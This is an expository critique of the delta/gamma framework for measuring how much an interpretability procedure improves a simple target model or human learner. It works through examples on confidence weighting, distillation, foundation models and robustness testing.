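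A more mathematical approach measures how well people can learn pure noise. A learner able to fit any random labelling can also find false patterns in real data. Zhu, Rogers and Gibson, in *Human Rademacher Complexity*, gave people n items, each with a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and later asked them to label the same items again. If f(xᵢ) is a person's answer for item i, the score is

|(2/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)|,

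averaged over people. Someone who reproduces every label scores 2, someone who gets half of them right scores 0, and someone who gets four out of five right scores 1.2. Formally, Rademacher complexity uses the best-fitting rule the learner could possibly come up with, so the experiment has to assume that participants are doing their best.

Eighty undergraduates each studied a sheet of 5, 10, 20 or 40 words or computer-drawn shapes for three minutes, did arithmetic to clear their memory, and then labelled the items. Scores fell as the number of items rose. From ten items upwards, they were higher for words than for shapes, because participants could invent stories and rules about words. With five items, nine out of ten participants in each group offered a rule for the random labels. One decided that the label depended on whether a word contained the letter T.

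These scores put a limit on how far a person's error on new cases can exceed their error on the examples they studied. With a chosen probability 1 − p, the difference is at most

R/2 + √[ln(1/p) / (2n)],

where R is the Rademacher complexity. With 40 examples, Zhu and colleagues calculated that someone who had learned every example would get at most 34% of new shapes or 53% of new words wrong. With five examples, the limits were 135% and 143%, which rule nothing out. One participant learned five words sorted by length without a mistake and then got 69% of new words wrong.

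If the information consists of examples, a researcher measuring delta must test on new cases, because a learner can recall the old ones perfectly and still have learned the wrong rule. Human capacity also changes with the material and the number of examples, so a researcher can't build it into a target model as a single number and reuse that number across studies.

It also changes with expertise, as Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge. Experts can absorb more detail, but they usually start with fewer mistakes. Suppose an explanation reduces a new receptionist's mistakes from 40 in 100 to 20, and an experienced one's from 20 to 16. Their deltas are 0.5 and 0.8. Pooling their mistakes gives 0.6, which matches neither receptionist's delta.

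Exclusions have a similar effect. Lage and colleagues dropped participants who failed two rounds of practice questions, along with six who took over five minutes on a question, and kept 367 of the 900. They were studying models meant for experts, so this was a reasonable way to find people comfortable with logical rules. But a delta from this sample applies only to people who could pass the practice test. If researchers give that test after participants have seen the explanation, they may exclude the people it confused.

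### Whether the class stayed fixed

Dhurandhar and colleagues also appeal to expertise when they defend adding 19 disease categories to the health-cost model. The model has 51 diagnostic inputs, far more than seven, so their defence depends on evidence that real experts can follow the model.

Even if a limit of 51 inputs were set in advance, the starting model would use only 32, and almost any 19 additional categories might improve it. A fairer starting point would be the original model plus 19 randomly chosen categories. Comparing the informed model with this one would separate the value of the selection from the value of having more inputs.

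### The starting point

The engineer's starting error was known because he was already running his plant when he received the rule list, but often the starting error is not recorded. In the experiment behind the decision-set entry, 47 students on a data-mining course at Stanford read rules that linked symptoms and habits to diseases. Some students received a decision set, in which every rule stands on its own. Others received a decision list, in which a rule applies only if none of the rules above it does. They answered ten true/false questions, such as whether respiratory illness and smoking were enough to be certain that a patient had lung cancer. Students with the decision set were right 97% of the time, and students with the decision list were right 82% of the time.

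No group answered without any rules. Dhurandhar and colleagues take guessing as the starting point, with an error of 50%, which gives

δ = 3/50 = 0.06 for the decision set, and δ = 18/50 = 0.36 for the list.

A student without the rules might have scored above the 50% expected from random guessing. The questions asked whether a few facts were enough to be absolutely sure of a diagnosis, and a cautious student could answer "no" every time. This student would score above 50% if most of the correct answers were "no". The table shows how delta changes with the assumed starting score.

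| Assumed score without rules | Delta, decision set | Delta, decision list |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 85% | 0.20 | 1.20 |

In the last row, the decision list counts as harmful, although no student's answer has changed. The comparison between the two formats does not depend on the starting point. Students with the list made six times as many mistakes as students with the decision set, so the set has a delta of 0.17 relative to the list. But the two groups answered questions about different rules, and one group's questions may have been easier.

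The same students also had to describe in their own words the patients who have a given disease. Independent evaluators marked 81% of the descriptions based on the decision set as correct, compared with 17% of those based on the list. A guessed description is unlikely to be correct, so the starting error is close to 100% and the deltas are about 0.19 for the decision set and 0.83 for the list. The decision set's delta is three times its delta on the true/false questions, even though the students answered from the same rules.

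In the test with handwritten digits, the procedure selected examples for a classifier, and the starting point was random selection. Dhurandhar and colleagues gave a nearest-prototype classifier 200 examples from a training set of 1,500 digits. It classified 79.2% of new digits correctly with examples from K-medoids, 76.3% with examples from MMD-critic and 74.1% with random ones. The delta for K-medoids is its error rate divided by the error rate with random examples, 20.8/25.9, or 0.80.

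MMD-critic would have a delta of 0.26 instead of 0.92 if it were measured against a classifier that guesses among the ten digits and so is wrong 90% of the time. Its delta would be 1.14 if it were measured against K-medoids.

MMD-critic's delta was 0.24 in the 2017 version of the paper and 0.92 in the 2018 version, and neither version explains the change. The most likely reason is that the earlier table printed the error itself, since an accuracy of 76.3% means an error of 0.237. In 2017 Dhurandhar and colleagues concluded from the low delta that MMD-critic "should be strongly preferred over random selection", but the 2018 delta, an 8% fall in error, supports a much weaker recommendation.

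The printed delta of 0.73 for K-medoids is harder to explain, because rounding alone could not produce it. It would require an accuracy of 81.1% for K-medoids or 71.5% for random selection. But an accuracy of 71.5% for random selection would also lower MMD-critic's delta to 0.83, so changing that accuracy cannot explain both printed deltas.

The entry for LIME also starts from random selection. LIME explains a complex model's individual predictions by fitting a simple model to its behaviour on similar cases. The test used book reviews and scored each explanation by the share of important words it picked out. LIME missed 7.9% of them and random selection missed 82.6%, which gives a delta of 0.1. But hardly anyone would explain a review by highlighting random words. If a simpler method found 70% of the important words, LIME's delta relative to that method would be 0.26.

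A weak starting point can show whether a procedure conveys anything at all. To show that the procedure is worth adopting, the researcher also needs a second starting point, the best alternative that people would otherwise use. Reporting a delta for each takes little work.

### The score and the task

The table lists a sparse logistic regression as the target model for LIME's 0.1, but that score concerns the words the explanation highlights, so it does not show whether the regression became better at classifying reviews. Similarly, the entry for tree extraction names a human as the recipient, but its delta describes trees. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) describes a separate test of understanding with 46 graduate students.

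Even two ordinary measures of predictive performance can disagree. In their test on home-loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO, Dhurandhar and colleagues report both accuracy and AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen bad borrower than to a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Target model | Accuracy before and after | Delta | AUC before and after | Delta |
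|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 71.1%, 71.6% | 0.98 | 76.8%, 77.6% | 0.96 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9%, 67.8% | 0.97 | 75.9%, 76.1% | 0.99 |

Naive Bayes gained slightly more from the information when measured by accuracy, but the tree gained slightly more when measured by AUC. Accuracy depends on which borrowers fall on the wrong side of one cut-off, whereas AUC depends on how the model ranks all of them. A lender with a fixed cut-off should therefore use the error at that cut-off, while one that expects to tighten or relax its standards has more reason to use AUC. The gains are small and reported without confidence intervals, so chance might explain the reversal. Even if it does, a researcher who computes both measures and reports only the better result will make her procedure look stronger than it is.

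The difficulty of the task matters too. Lage and colleagues asked participants to predict a recommendation, and also asked whether changing one symptom or setting would change whether a recommendation was correct. Participants made more mistakes on these "what if" questions than on simple predictions, but the same sources of complexity slowed them down on both. An easy task may therefore be enough to show which of two explanations is simpler to use. The size of delta will differ between the tasks, because the starting errors differ.

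Some tasks have no right answers to count errors against. For an algorithm that sorts customers into groups, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest using an established quality measure such as the silhouette, which is high when members of each group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The highest possible silhouette is 1, so the loss can be 1 minus the silhouette. If the silhouette improves from 0.40 to 0.55, delta is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. To test whether the recipient has learned about causes, they propose asking it, before and after it receives the information, what would have happened under different circumstances.

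### Which cases count

To focus the test on one sort of case, the researcher gives each case i a weight wᵢ, and the error becomes

e = Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Here the weights affect only how the researcher counts mistakes. This is different from weighting the training cases, which is one way of passing information to the target model.

Suppose again that the clinic's mistakes rise from 2 to 4 among patients under 25 and fall from 18 to 12 among older ones. With equal weights, delta is 0.8. If each young patient counts five times as much as an older one, the weighted mistakes rise from 28 to 32 and delta is 1.14. The break-even weight is three, so a manager who cares about young patients more than three times as much as older ones should prefer the old tree.

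For a question about a single patient, the weights fall gradually as other patients become less similar. The researcher has to define similarity and choose how quickly the weights fall. If they fall quickly, the test stays close to that patient but relies on few cases. If 20 of the clinic's 100 patients are under 25 and each counts five times as much as each of the others, the test is about as precise as one with 56 equally weighted patients, by the usual approximation (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ².

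The starting model must also suit the cases in the test. If the clinic compares a tree trained on all patients with an informed tree trained mainly on young ones, part of any gain comes from the change in training data. To isolate the effect of the information, the clinic should train both trees for young patients and give the information to only one.

### What to fix before measuring

Before looking at any results, the researcher should write down:

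- the target model and a checkable limit on what it may become, such as "linear, at most 51 diagnostic inputs"; for people, the expertise required and the grounds for exclusion
- the starting point, measured on the same task if possible, and the best existing alternative
- the task, the reference answers and the loss, including time if speed matters
- the test cases, their weights and any groups that will have their own delta
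- the smallest gain that would justify using the procedure

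## Passing information to the target model

With the target model, task and starting point settled, delta depends on what the procedure passes on and whether the target model can use it. The usual forms are these:

| Information | What happens in training | Target models that can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The complex model's predictions replace the recorded outcomes | Any classifier |
| Confidence scores | The target model fits probabilities instead of yes/no outcomes | Models whose loss accepts fractions, such as neural networks |
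| Instance weights | Some training cases count more than others | Any model whose training method accepts weights |
| Features | The target model gains or loses inputs | Linear models, trees, people |
| Rules | The target model takes over ready-made conditions | Rule lists, trees, people |
| Prototypes | The target model compares new cases with chosen examples | Nearest-prototype classifiers, people |

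A binary label can record that a patient missed her appointment, but not whether patients like her miss 95% of their appointments or 55%. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that information from a complex model could be anything that reduces this uncertainty before the target model trains. They also allow information that selects one training method from a family.

The same form of information can help or harm the target model. In the test with handwritten digits, the nearest-prototype classifier was right 85.2% of the time with examples from a method called ProtoDash and 70.1% of the time with examples from another, P-lasso. The deltas against random examples were 0.57 for ProtoDash and 1.15 for P-lasso.

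### Weighting cases by confidence

The IBM group's own procedure passes on instance weights. In its most careful form it has five steps:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves.
2. Train the complex model on one half.
3. Run the complex model on the other half and note the probability it gives to each case's recorded label.
4. Use that probability as the case's weight.
5. Train the target model on this other half with and without the weights, and compare the two errors on separate test cases.

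A low weight means the complex model assigns the recorded label a low probability. The label may be wrong, or the case may be an exception that a small model can fit only by misclassifying ordinary cases.

Suppose the clinic's target model can use only one test, whether the patient booked more than a certain number of weeks ahead. It has seven patients to learn from.

| Weeks ahead | Outcome | Large program's confidence in that outcome |
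|---|---|---|
| 1 | Came | 0.95 |
| 2 | Came | 0.90 |
| 3 | Missed | 0.20 |
| 4 | Missed | 0.30 |
| 5 | Came | 0.90 |
| 6 | Missed | 0.90 |
| 7 | Missed | 0.95 |

Without weights, the best cut-off is two weeks, which gets only the week-five patient wrong. A five-week cut-off gets the patients at weeks three and four wrong. With weights, the weighted error is 0.90 for the two-week cut-off and 0.50 for the five-week cut-off, so the model switches to five weeks.

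If the large program's probabilities are right, seven new patients with the same booking times would lead to an average of 2.7 mistakes under the two-week cut-off and 0.9 under the five-week one, so delta is 0.33. But if the program is wrong about weeks three and four, and 80% and 70% of those patients respectively miss their appointments, the averages are 1.7 and 1.9. Delta is then 1.12, which means the weights have made the target model worse.

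The example also shows why the procedure splits the data. A large program trained on these seven patients might give every recorded outcome a confidence near 1. The weights would then be nearly equal, and the clinic would end up with the two-week cut-off again.

### The error bound

Dhurandhar and colleagues justify the weights with an upper limit on the target model's error. They assume that the complex model's probabilities are the true ones, so a label it gives a probability of 80% occurs 80% of the time. This assumption fails in the toy example when the program is wrong about weeks three and four.

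Let p_C be the complex model's probabilities and p_T the target model's, with labels +1 and −1. The proof splits the target model's error into the error it would have if its own probabilities were true and the extra error that arises because the complex model's probabilities are true instead.

The extra error cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is the largest difference between the chances they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. KL in turn is no greater than the cross-entropy, L, the average over cases of

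−p_C(+1) log p_T(+1) − p_C(−1) log p_T(−1).

The remaining part of the error is small when the target model strongly prefers one label. If m is the margin, the absolute difference between log p_T(+1) and log p_T(−1), this part is at most the average of e^(−m). Combining the two gives

error² ≤ L + 2 × average of e^(−2m).

The bound is very loose. If both models give 90% to the same label in every case, the target model's error is 10%. L is 0.325 and the margin term is 0.025, so the bound guarantees only that the error is below 59%, which is worse than guessing. The bound gives a reason to make L small, but nobody could use it to predict delta.

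The argument also supports distillation, which trains the target model on the complex model's scores, better than it supports the weights. L contains both labels for every case, each multiplied by the complex model's probability, so minimising it amounts to the simplest form of distillation. The weighting procedure keeps only the recorded label, and it usually leaves out the margin term, which is hard to add to an arbitrary training method. The weights also cause overconfidence. If a label occurs 80% of the time, its cases get a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.2, so the label makes up 0.64/0.68, or 94%, of the total weight, and a flexible target model would learn 94% instead of 80%.

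For yes/no tasks, the same paper derives a second version that is tight. If the complex model gives its preferred label a probability p, a target model that disagrees is wrong with probability p instead of 1 − p, so disagreement raises the probability of error by 2p − 1. This version replaces each recorded label with the complex model's prediction and weights the case by p − ½, so a case with p = ½ has no weight. It still assumes that p is correct.

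### Smells, photographs, wafers and loans

| Task | Complex model's error | Target model's error | Delta, weighting | Delta, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant smells | 24% | 32% (lasso) | 0.81 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 15.5% | 20% to 27% (four small networks) | 0.87 to 0.89 | 1.13 to 1.27 |
| Etching of wafers | 8.8% | 25.7% (tree) | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Home loans | 26.6% | 28.9% (tree), 33.1% (naive Bayes) | 0.98, 0.97 | not tested |

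To predict smells, Dhurandhar and colleagues used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, as the complex model and averaged the errors over ten splits of the data. The weighted lasso closed three quarters of the gap with the forest. Its five most important inputs described a molecule's shape and how charge moves within it. Experts began further studies based on these inputs, but the researchers did not test whether the experts became better at predicting smells.

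The baseline in the photograph test favors the weights. The complex model was trained on 30,000 photographs and the small networks on a separate 20,000, with or without weights. Someone with all 50,000 labels could train a small network on all the photographs, and training with the weights might not do better than that. The comparison is fair for a company that has few records of its own but has access to a complex model trained on a larger collection.

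Distillation adjusts the complex model's scores with a "temperature" before passing them on. Temperatures above 1 flatten the scores, so that unlikely categories count for more, and those below 1 sharpen them. The researchers tried temperatures from 0.5 to 50. The best was the lowest, 0.5, which brought the scores closest to plain labels. At that temperature, the largest of the small networks classified 77.2% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 79.9% after ordinary training.

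Dhurandhar and colleagues suspect that distillation suits networks that keep their depth and lose only width, whereas their own networks lost depth. The loss they describe also uses only the softened scores, while many distillation methods mix in the recorded labels. Their result is good evidence against this form of distillation for these networks, but weak evidence against distillation in general. Weighting does have the practical advantage of working with any loss, including those of models that produce no probabilities.

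The wafer data had 5,104 measurements per wafer, and the complex model was a network with five hidden layers of 1,024 units each. The home-loan test used boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the ones before it, to predict whether a borrower would fall more than 90 days behind. The researchers tuned the weighted and unweighted loan models the same way, which removes one common source of false gains. The complex loan model was wrong about more than a quarter of borrowers and had little useful information to pass to the target model. The descriptions of these two tests don't mention a separate half of the data for scoring, so some of the weights may come from cases the complex model had trained on.

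### When the complex model is nearly always certain

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested whether the most accurate complex model gives the lowest delta, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The complex models were five neural networks with about 1.2 million, 670,000, 400,000, 50,000 and 25,000 parameters, and the target model was a single-layer network with 8,000 parameters. They followed the five steps above for each of ten random splits and tested on 10,000 digits.

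Accuracy fell with each reduction in network size. All five networks helped the target model, but the one with 50,000 parameters helped most, with a delta of 0.95, compared with 0.98 for the largest and most accurate. The largest network's confidence was close to 1 for almost 98% of the digits, so using its weights was almost the same as using none. The researchers compare it to a teacher who knows a subject too well to tell which parts a student will find hard.

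The effect is small. If the target model misclassified 800 of the 10,000 digits, which is typical for such a simple network, the two deltas would differ by 24 digits. The finding also depends on the procedure, as the researchers acknowledge. The largest network may contain useful information that its final confidence does not reflect.

That idea led to ProfWeight, the 2018 procedure behind the two most accurate etching trees. ProfWeight attaches a linear classifier, called a probe, to each successive layer of a deep network and trains it to predict the label from that layer's output, without changing the network. A clearly written 4 gets a high score even from the early probes, while a badly written one gets a high score only near the end, if at all. The average score therefore separates easy cases from hard ones even when the final score is near 1 for both.

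Probes on early layers can be too inaccurate to help. In the network for photographs, the first probe was right 30% of the time, the thirteenth 76% and the last 84.5%. ProfWeight averages only the probes that are more accurate than the target model. A variant learns the weights by alternating between training the target model and training a small network that converts probe scores into weights. A penalty keeps the average weight near 1, because otherwise the easiest way to reduce the weighted loss would be to set every weight to zero.

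On the etching data, averaging the layers made the tree ten points more accurate than weighting by the final score did. With 30,000 test wafers, sampling chance can account for less than half a point. On the photographs, averaging gained at most 0.7 points over the final score and lost 0.1 for one of the four networks. Dhurandhar and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the less accurate photograph network, whose final scores already varied, though two datasets are limited evidence for that explanation. They also point out that calibration, which adjusts scores to match actual frequencies, would not help, since most of an accurate model's scores would stay above 90%.

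### Using what the target model already knows

A weight from the complex model alone treats two cases alike if the complex model finds both easy, even if the target model already handles one of them. In *Enhancing Simple Models by Exploiting What They Already Know* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and Luss, 2020), the weight is a ratio instead:

weight = complex model's confidence in the label / target model's confidence in the label.

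If the clinic's large program gives two outcomes 0.9 each, and the small tree gives them 0.9 and 0.45, their weights are 1 and 2. A case given 0.9 by the program and 0.05 by the tree would get a weight of 18. The method, called SRatio, sets weights above a chosen cut-off to zero because the target model will probably never get such cases right. This removed less than 1% of the training cases.

SRatio also extends the idea of probes to other complex models. For a model of 100 boosted trees, the first ten trees serve as the crudest version, the first twenty as the next, and so on. The numerator is the average confidence of all versions that are more accurate than the target model.

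The researchers tested two complex models (boosted trees and a random forest) with two target models (a tree and a linear classifier) on six datasets, which makes 24 combinations. Counting from their table of errors, the target model's error changed as follows:

| Information | Error fell | No change | Error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex model's predictions as labels | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Weights from final confidence | 13 | 7 | 4 |
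| SRatio weights | 21 | 3 | 0 |

Many of the changes are within the margins of error, but the overall pattern favours SRatio. The researchers tuned SRatio's two settings for each dataset by cross-validation, which gave it an advantage over plain confidence weights, which have no settings to tune. In the best case, the error of a single tree that classifies radar signals fell from 10.95% to 8.57% (a delta of 0.78), close to the 8.10% of the 100 boosted trees. On ovarian cancer data, the linear classifier's error of 1.56% was already lower than either complex model's, and no procedure changed it.

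Plain confidence weights emphasise cases far from the boundary between categories, while SRatio gives its highest weights to cases near it. Only about half of the near neighbours of these highly weighted cases in the two main categories share their label. SRatio's better results suggest that a small model gains more from borderline cases it can learn than from further training on easy ones.

The theory again does not match the algorithm. The 2020 paper proves that a weighted loss plus a correction is an upper bound on the target model's ordinary loss, but the proof assumes that weights are at least 1 and are capped at the cut-off. The algorithm uses weights below 1 and sets those above the cut-off to zero.

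### Foundation models and language models

Since 2025, the complex model has often been one that was not trained for the specific task. A tabular foundation model learns from very many tables, often artificial ones, and then predicts labels for new rows of an unfamiliar table, given that table's labelled rows. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a tool that converts such a model into a small neural network or a set of trees for one dataset.

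The certainty problem is extreme in these models. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pocket Foundation Models* that a foundation model scoring a row it has just been given reproduces the answer with over 99.9% confidence. They therefore divide the data into five parts and score each part with a model that has been given only the other four. This leaves every row available for training the target model, which a split into halves would not.

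On 153 datasets, their best foundation model raised the average AUC of boosted trees from 0.872 to 0.882, a delta of 0.92. Unlike on MNIST, the most accurate foundation model also produced the best target models, probably because the trees received scores for every category instead of one weight per case, and each set had up to 300 trees to fit them. When the target models were small neural networks, the second most accurate foundation model produced slightly better ones than the most accurate did, with an average AUC of 0.846 against 0.842. A set of 300 trees is too large for a person to read, so the gain is in speed rather than comprehensibility.

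In a smaller experiment on five datasets, small neural networks did better with plain labels (0.863) than with the foundation model's scores (0.829). Tanna and colleagues report a p-value of 0.004 for this difference, but the statistical test they name cannot produce a value below 0.03 from five datasets. The difference may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than they report.

In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) pass features to a more readable target model, a generalized additive model. This model adds up one curve per input, so a person can inspect each curve separately, but it misses interactions between inputs unless someone adds them as extra terms. The procedure finds the combinations of inputs that most affect a foundation model's predictions and adds the most frequent ones to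 the target model.

Among nine ways of choosing interactions, the new procedure had an average rank of 3.5 on regression tasks, against 4.6 for the standard method. Ranks show which method tends to win but not by how much, so they can't be used to calculate a delta. Both methods added the same number of terms, which made the comparison fair in a way that the health-cost comparison was not. But the new procedure could choose combinations of three inputs and the standard method only pairs, so the hypothesis class differed slightly.

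In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026), a language model is given up to 100 labelled cases and writes one rule as a short piece of code. The program around it scores the rule on all the training data, gives more weight to cases the rules do not yet explain, and prompts the model for another rule. A comparison keeps the rest of the program the same but replaces the language model with a conventional search given the same number of cases. With 1,200 training cases, the average error on seven datasets was 22.5% with the language model and 23.4% with the search, a difference of 0.96 percentage points. A conventional search through all the data had a lower error than the language model, at 22.0%, except when the language model also received statistics from the full data.

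Part of the gain comes from the language model's prior knowledge of the subject. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of all inputs and categories with meaningless codes, the error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. On texts such as reviews and spam, where knowledge of language matters more, the error with 750 training cases was 16.4%, against 26.0% for the search (a ratio of 0.63). Some of these texts might have been in the model's training data, but the model also did better on a dataset whose labels appeared after its training ended. One weakness is that only the prompt restricts the form of the rules. The program would accept more complicated code, so a researcher measuring delta should check each rule.

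*From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help build a decision tree when there are only a handful of labelled cases. The model is given the names and types of the inputs but no individual records. It proposes simple conditions, such as an age of at least 20, and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10. An algorithm then builds a shallow tree from these conditions. At each branch, it starts with the conditions rated highest and picks the one that best separates the labelled cases. Finally, the language model reviews each path and can change the prediction at its end. The tree's fixed depth keeps the hypothesis class constant, but the review can override predictions fitted to the labelled cases, so the test cases must not be used in it.

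### People as the source

People can pass on information through the same channels. In *Talking Trees* (2025), language-model agents build decision trees, and an expert can give them instructions in ordinary language, such as to emphasize fairness more or to treat missing values in a certain way. If the expert wants fairness, a delta computed from ordinary errors could exceed 1 even though the tree does what she asked.

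Kumar and colleagues compared rules from two sources for extracting values from medical notes. A developer working with a leading coding model produced rules that scored 95.3 out of 100, on a measure that combines missed and wrong values. Rules from their automatic procedure, which used a much weaker model, scored 93.7. The developer therefore added little here, though the two approaches also used different language models.

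Human-written explanations are a less reliable kind of information. In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) gave them to two language models, T5 and BART, on five datasets. ECQA and the two versions of CoS-E contain multiple-choice commonsense questions. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in ComVE it decides which of two sentences defies common sense. The table gives T5's accuracy, with deltas in brackets.

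| Dataset | No explanations | Explanations only at the test | Explanations in training and at the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 74.6% (0.59) | 98.9% (0.03) |
| CoS-E, version 1.11 | 60.8% | 61.0% (0.99) | 80.3% (0.50) |
| CoS-E, version 1.0 | 69.5% | 64.5% (1.16) | 87.8% (0.40) |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 67.6% (3.48) | 98.1% (0.20) |
| ComVE | 88.0% | 52.7% (3.94) | 94.9% (0.43) |

The same explanations almost quadrupled T5's mistakes on ComVE when it had never been trained with explanations, and more than halved its mistakes when it had. A small share of the training data was enough to teach the models to use explanations, but they then depended on them and did worse than ordinary models when the explanations were missing. Asking a model to write an explanation along with its answer lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 64.6% on CoS-E and from 57.2% to 51.3% on ECQA.

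A model that relies on explanations also needs a new one for every case, whereas the clinic can discard its weights once the tree is trained. The people who wrote the explanations usually knew the correct answer, so the near-perfect score on ECQA may be largely due to label leakage.

Yao and colleagues combine the two effects in a score called TREU, which adds the gain in accuracy with training to the gain without it. For T5 on e-SNLI, this is 0.074 − 0.231 = −0.157. TREU ranks the five datasets in the same order for both language models, while the gain without training reverses the last two for BART. But it is better to report the two gains separately, because the negative total for T5 doesn't show that the explanations helped once the model had been trained to use them.

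They suspect that negation causes much of the harm. People tend to explain why two sentences are unrelated by saying what is not the case, and the accuracy of models without training on explanations fell by more than 40% on such pairs. The unfamiliar format could also be a cause, since these models had never seen text added after a question. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length would distinguish between these two causes. If accuracy fell just as far, the content of the explanations would not be the cause.

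## Testing the robustness of the informed model

After training with explanations, T5 answered more questions correctly, but it did worse than an ordinary model when the explanations were missing. A procedure can therefore raise a target model's score on ordinary test data while making the model more fragile. Dhurandhar and colleagues added gamma to their definition to measure this fragility.

### Definition 4.1

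The researcher needs two samples of cases, an ordinary one from the test distribution and an altered one. Let e_T(M) be model M's average loss on the ordinary sample and e_R(M) its average loss on the altered one. Under Definition 4.1, a procedure is (δ, γ)-interpretable if it produces a model M′ in the same hypothesis class as M that satisfies both

e_T(M′) ≤ δ × e_T(M)

and

e_R(M′) − e_T(M′) ≤ γ × [e_R(M) − e_T(M)].

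The first line is delta, measured on a sample. The second line, gamma, compares how much each model's error rises on the altered data. In the clinic example, the old tree made ten more mistakes on the altered data and the new tree made six more, so gamma is 6/10, or 0.6.

Some digital copies of the 2017 and 2018 papers are missing the minus signs in the second line, so the errors appear to be multiplied. The proof of Proposition 1 writes out all four terms and shows that they are subtractions.

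Proposition 1 assumes that the altered cases come from the same distribution as the ordinary ones. The expected rise in error is then zero for both models, so the second condition becomes 0 ≤ 0, which is true for any gamma, and only delta remains. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that robustness is a separate issue only because test sets are incomplete. If the clinic could test its tree on every record it will ever receive, the ordinary error would already include the mistakes on mistyped records. That is correct for the average error, but the average can be low even when the tree fails on a rare kind of record. If one record in 200 is mistyped and the tree gets all of those wrong, its error rises by at most half a percentage point.

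The same reasoning explains the many zeros in the published results. Where nobody ran a robustness test, Dhurandhar and colleagues treat the altered distribution as identical to the ordinary one and report a gamma of 0. Seven of the 13 entries in their 2018 comparison table are zeros of this kind, as are their results for smells, photographs, wafers and loans. "Not tested" would be a clearer entry, because a measured gamma of 0 would mean that the informed target model lost no performance on altered data.

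### Where the altered data come from

Dhurandhar and colleagues list three sources of altered data:

- Adversarial changes. An algorithm or a person looks for small changes to an input that make the model fail, such as changes to an image that a human would not notice. They also cite Lipton's example of borrowers who manipulate their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits.
- Shifted populations. The model meets cases with a different mix from those it was trained on, as when a clinic opens a branch in another town.
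- Random noise. The researcher slightly disturbs the inputs or flips a small share of the labels.

They add that the altered cases should be at least moderately likely to occur in the target distribution. The clinic has good reason to test the model on mistyped birth dates, but not on patients aged 300.

The researchers' own test of a shifted population used handwritten digits. They measured the nearest-prototype classifier's error on one representative test set and on ten skewed sets, each containing images of only one digit. The gammas for five ways of choosing examples all fell between 0.96 and 0.98, which they interpreted as marginally better robustness than random selection. But the ten digits are about equally common, so ten single-digit sets of equal size are together nearly equivalent to one ordinary test set. If the researchers averaged the ten errors, the increase in error from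 the representative set would be close to zero for every model, and gamma would be a ratio of two tiny differences. The error on the worst digit would have been more informative.

### Flipped labels

The only published gamma for random noise comes from the simulated points on either side of a curve. With 10% of the labels flipped, the original straight line's accuracy fell from 0.766 to 0.71 and the informed line's from 0.782 to 0.722. The rises in error are therefore 0.056 and 0.060, and

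γ = 0.060 / 0.056 = 1.071.

Dhurandhar and colleagues call the procedure (0.931, 1.071)-interpretable, which suggests that the line became more accurate but less robust. Most of the apparent loss of robustness comes from how the second number is calculated.

Suppose a model has error e on a yes/no task, and the researcher flips each test label with probability p. A correct answer becomes wrong with probability p, and a wrong answer becomes correct with the same probability. The new error is

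e(1 − p) + (1 − e)p = e + p(1 − 2e),

so the error rises by p(1 − 2e). This rise is larger for a more accurate model, because it has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones that a flip can rescue. If e′ is the informed target model's error, p cancels out and

γ = (1 − 2e′) / (1 − 2e).

Gamma is above 1 whenever the procedure improves a model that was already better than guessing. For the straight line, the formula gives 0.564/0.532, or 1.06. If all 1,000 simulated points were scored, the measured rises differ from the predicted ones by only three or four points each, which chance could easily explain.

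The formula also settles an inconsistency in the 2018 paper, which gives the share of flipped labels as 5% in one place and 10% in another. Flipping 5% would raise the errors by only about 0.027 and 0.028, so 10% fits the reported accuracies.

Flipping test labels changes neither the inputs nor the model's predictions, so it can't show whether the model is robust to noisy records. Adding noise to the inputs would test that. Flipping training labels and then retraining both models would test whether the procedure protects against bad training data.

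### A poor model can look robust

A model that ignores its inputs performs the same when they change. If the clinic replaced its tree with a coin flip, it would make about 50 mistakes on ordinary records and about 50 on mistyped ones, so gamma would be 0. The table compares the coin flip with three other possible replacements for the old tree.

| Model | Mistakes, ordinary records | Mistakes, mistyped records | Gamma | Mistakes on mistyped records, relative to old tree |
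|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tree | 20 | 30 | | |
| New tree | 16 | 22 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| More accurate tree | 10 | 22 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| Less accurate tree | 30 | 32 | 0.2 | 1.07 |
| Coin flip | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.67 |

The coin ranks first by gamma and the more accurate tree ranks last, even though that tree makes the fewest mistakes on ordinary records and ties for the fewest on mistyped ones. The last column is delta computed on the altered data, and it orders the models sensibly. For the straight line with flipped labels it is 0.278/0.29, or 0.96, so the informed line was still better.

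In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) fitted simple models, called surrogates, to imitate a neural network that predicts whether pupils will graduate from high school on time. They built the surrogates on data from one school district and measured their fidelity to the network on data from another.

| Surrogate | First district | Second district | Relative drop |
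|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.57 | 16% |
| MUSE (two-level decision sets) | 0.66 | 0.51 | 23% |
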